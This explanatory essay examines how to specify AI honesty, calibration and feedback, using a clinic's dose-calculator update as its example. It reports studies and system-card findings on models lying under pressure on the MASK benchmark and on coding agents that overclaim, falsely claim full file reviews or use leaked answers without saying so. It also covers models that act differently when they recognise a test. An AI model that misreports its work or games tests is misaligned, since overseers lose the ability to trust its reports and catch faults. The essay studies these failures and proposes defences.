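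Even this standard would cover only errors that the supplier thought to define. A requirement that driving software recognise people would not have covered Cruise's error about where the person was. The standard would also allow true statements that cause harm, such as the calendar agent's email.

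## Can honesty be specified without the control structure?

Honesty seems easier than accuracy to specify for a model by itself, because an honesty test compares what the model states with what it internally represents as true. A supplier can run such a test before it has any customers. Accuracy tests compare the model's output with the world, and which errors matter depends on the system around the model.

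Honesty matters especially for agents, because people often learn what an agent has done from its report. Suppose the clinic has an agent update the dose calculator in its prescribing software. The agent changes the code, runs 40 tests and reports to the clinic's software manager, who decides whether to install the update that evening. In STPA's terms, the manager is the controller, installing the update is her control action, and the report is her feedback. The hazard is that clinicians use a calculator that recommends unsafe doses.

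### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that people often confuse. A system is:

- **truthful** if it states only what is true;
- **honest** if it states only what it believes;
- **undeluded** if it believes only what is true.

A system that is honest and not deluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state falsehoods. If the agent tested last week's copy of the calculator, thinking it was the new one, its report that "All 40 tests passed" could be honest but false.

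Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty, partly because it is hard to establish what a system believes. They also warn of "strategic delusion", in which an agent trained with rewards for both reporting success and being honest can earn both by coming to believe that it succeeded, perhaps by overlooking failed tests.

Another difficulty is deciding whose beliefs count. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a company's spokesperson says something that she believes but other staff know to be false. The company has misled people even though she was honest. The same can happen when an agent delegates work to other agents, called subagents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Whether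 the resulting report is honest depends on whether analysts assess the main agent alone or together with its subagents.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a current AI system could have recognised as such. They decided against a rule covering only damaging falsehoods because enforcing it would mean tracing the effects of each statement. Their standard therefore deliberately leaves out most of the control structure, though it lets the acceptable likelihood of error vary with context. It almost never requires a system to disclose anything.

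Calibration concerns confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(S is true | stated confidence in S is p) = p

If a system is well calibrated, 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence should be true. An honest system can fail this test by being sincerely overconfident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were.

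A supplier can measure calibration without knowing the customer's system, but not how confident the model should be before it answers. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and s the cost of silence. Answering is better than silence if p·b − (1 − p)·c > −s, which gives:

p > (c − s) / (b + c)

If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and not answering does no harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% confident. If not answering does 10 times as much harm as a right dose does good, perhaps because nobody else can supply a dose in time, the threshold falls to 45%.

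General benchmarks have to assume how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Their net scores were about the same, but a clinic that could easily look up a dose elsewhere might prefer the older model.

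### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

A more capable model knows more facts, so it can look more honest on a test that really measures knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid this problem by comparing a model's statements with its own answers to neutral questions. They count an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when it isn't pressed to say something else.

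Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

1. The evaluators ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers establish the belief, B.
2. They give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to state something false, and record its statement, S.
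3. A second language model works out which answer, if any, each response gives.
4. A program counts a lie if S differs from B, and an inaccuracy if B differs from the truth, T.

The model has lied if it puts the poverty rate above 5% in neutral conversation and then below 5% in a press statement. If it gives the lower figure both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts put the model in a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient, or give it private information and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

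Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 had the highest (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends on design and fine-tuning as well as on general capability.

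The automated scoring agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When GPT-4o was asked in a follow-up, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases.

*The MASK Benchmark* scores honesty as the share of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasive answers raise the score. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the benchmark, one of its developers defends this choice on the grounds that a model that always evades tells no lies of commission. Such a model would score 100% but be useless to the clinic's manager.

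MASK can also miss lies because it checks only one fact per response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same response, or deceive in another way. The paper adds that this matters less when evaluators only want to compare models.

Even this test assumes something about the audience. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie includes the intent that a receiver believe it. MASK builds that intent into its scenarios and does not check for it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a lie in this sense only if the model meant somebody to believe it.

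### Later scores

Some newer models do much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model, a model for programming. Evaluators don't all treat evasive answers the same way, so scores from different reports may not be comparable.

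Progress has not been steady either. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored lower than the Claude models that Anthropic had released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt asked for it, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised these claims as false but considered them low-harm.

Whether a false statement is harmful depends on who will read it. A false account of the moon landing is harmless in a novelist's draft, but not in a pupil's history lesson. MASK leaves out obvious fiction but otherwise counts every lie equally, regardless of harm. This is reasonable for a supplier that can't tell who will read the text.

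A high honesty score on MASK may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high scores but about average win rates. This is weak evidence, since winning also takes skill and the game calls for deceit, but it suggests that a model can score well on MASK and still deceive competently when its role requires it.

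### Four ways to report that the tests passed

The clinic's manager reads "All 40 tests passed." The same sentence can be true or false, and honest or dishonest:

| | The agent believes it | The agent does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | It ran the tests on the new version, and all passed | It misread an old log and concluded that three tests had failed, but reported that all had passed, which they had |
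| **False** | It ran the tests on last week's version by mistake, and three would fail on the new one | It ran the tests on the new version and saw three fail |

Either false report leads her to install a faulty calculator if she believes it and nothing else stops her. The clinic's own server would prevent this if it reran the tests and blocked any version that failed. She can't tell from the wording whether a report is an honest mistake or a lie, though the difference affects what she should do next. Asking which version the agent tested would probably expose the mistake, but a dishonest agent might lie again.

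Honest mistakes of this kind seem to happen in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to fix a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. Nothing in the account suggests the agent knew this when it reported the fix.

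The true but dishonest report does no harm that evening because the update is sound. But it gives the manager a false impression of the agent, and after a few such reports she may stop checking.

Even the true and honest report can mislead her. If none of the 40 tests covers doses for children, and she takes "all tests passed" to mean that the calculator is safe for children, her process model is wrong even though the agent made no false statement. The report is also useless if she gets it after she has installed the update.

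### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. Of 339 separately collected claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time.

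These figures measure agreement with the records, not honesty. An agent may have misunderstood its results, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. For the manager, though, comparing a report with a log is more practical than trying to work out what the agent believed.

Smyth and colleagues ran a controlled test. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection, including a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted within the models' limits, and the prompts asked the agents to describe the scope of their review. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns show how they reported the incomplete reviews:

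| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Under a rule against false statements, Grok-4.6 would look by far the best of the 12 models, because it seldom claimed to have done a full review when it had not. But in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews, it left users unaware that anything had been missed, compared with 59% for Opus 5. If the manager needs to know which files nobody has checked, silence is as bad for her as a false claim.

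Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. They missed more defects because they left files unread, and their false claims took away the user's reason to look for those defects. When the researchers required several models to use subagents, the agents covered more files, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

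Anthropic reports far lower rates from its own training. An automated classifier flagged episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments that the models shared, the flagged rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The rate that Yang and colleagues found is about 200 times the Mythos 5.1 rate, but they also counted unsupported claims, while the classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions. The tasks were also different.

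Different tests can give very different rates for the same model. The classifier flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.46% of episodes, while Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic card gave Sonnet 4.6 a dishonesty rate of 65.2% on summaries of code. A requirement such as "fewer than 1% of reports are dishonest" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks and what counts as dishonest.

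Omissions can also be common where outright contradictions are rare. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks with the solution left in the files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Even if its code was correct and its report contained no false sentence, a manager who wanted to know whether the agent could solve such problems by itself would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

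### The case for specifying honesty separately

Developers can change a model's honesty without changing anything around it, so no customer has to redesign a procedure or describe a control structure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers adjusted Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity as it wrote, and its MASK score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%.

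A supplier can also test honesty once for many customers. A clinic, a bank and an army need different reports, but none of them wants an agent to state that a test passed when the agent's own record shows that it failed.

The strongest reason is that lies may become more frequent under pressure. Suppose a share r of updates is faulty. The agent reports every sound update as passing, and also a share f of the faulty ones. If the manager reads "passed", the probability that the update is faulty is:

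P(faulty | "passed") = r·f / (r·f + 1 − r)

If r is 20% and f is 10%, the probability is 2.4%. Since f includes both honest mistakes and lies, a manager who knew f would not need to know how much of it was due to each. But she may have measured f on routine updates. If the agent is more willing to lie when a release is urgent, and f rises to 50%, the probability becomes 11.1%. An agent that stayed honest under pressure would not add lies to its mistakes on the evenings when they would do the most harm.

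Tests before release provide only limited assurance of honesty, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema criticises Anthropic for not showing how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These limits apply to most tests of behaviour, so they are a reason to keep checking honesty in use rather than to give up specifying it.

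### What only the control structure can determine

A rule of honesty restricts what an agent may say but doesn't specify what it must report. For example, an agent that ran 12 of 40 tests can honestly report "All the tests I ran passed." Evans and colleagues would count the misleading use of a true statement as a failure of broad truthfulness, but they leave this out of their main standard because it is hard to define precisely. Yet feedback often depends on the agent not misleading in this way. People can cause the same problem, as Cruise did when its account to regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

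As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would consider its earlier statement misleading. This could expose the 28 missing tests only if somebody asks, so the clinic would need a procedure that requires the manager or a program to ask before each installation.

Another option is to require a model to mention anything it regards as important. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1, mostly in an early version and in transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged. In some cases, the model appeared to regard a caveat as important but left it out of its response. A supplier might be able to train against such omissions. But the model may lack information about what is important to the clinic. It has no reason to mention that it skipped the tests for children's doses unless it has information that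 the clinic treats children.

Whether an honest message is safe also depends on who receives it. The calendar agent's email was true and presumably honest, but it was dangerous because it went to Bob. A rule that an agent must disclose everything relevant would make such leaks more likely. In the clinic, whoever can stop the installation needs to hear about a failed test, and a message sent to the programmer who requested the update may not reach that person in time.

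The format of a report can determine whether an honest disclosure has any effect. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks that it could not complete without editing the tests, because two of them contradicted each other. The model had to submit "done" or "not done" with a written report. When its instructions forbade editing the tests and included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it submitted "done" in 4 of 12 runs but disclosed the failure in the written report. Two of those four were higher-stakes runs, which made up half of the total.

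With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. A manager who read the four reports that disclosed the failure would have learned of it, but a program that read only the word "done" would have installed the update. The model hid nothing in any of the pilot's 36 runs, so more honesty would not have fixed this. The designers would have to make installation depend on the test results, or make the program treat any disclosed failure as "not done".

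The clinic therefore needs two requirements:

The requirement for the model is that the agent does not say a test passed, or that it checked a file, if its own record shows otherwise. The requirement for the system is that the manager receives a list of every test that failed or did not run on the version she is about to install, by 6 pm and before anyone can install an update.

The supplier can test the first on many kinds of task and publish the results along with its assumptions, as it could for dose errors. Only the clinic can write the second, because it depends on when she installs updates and what she has to decide. Software can meet much of the second without the model by copying the results directly from the tests.

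### When feedback depends on honesty

Honesty isn't enough for adequate feedback, because an honest agent can be mistaken, silent or late. It isn't always necessary either. If the clinic's server reruns all the tests and the manager relies on those results, a dishonest report from the agent need not affect her decision. Checking reports against records can also make up for some dishonesty. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each report with the agent's log. It scored 93.06% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than a model simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

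Such a detector can check only what the log contains. It can show whether the agent ran a test, but perhaps not whether the agent noticed something odd in the children's doses that no test covers. If the manager has no other way to learn of such a doubt, she depends on the agent's honesty and calibration, and on an instruction to report doubts as well as results.
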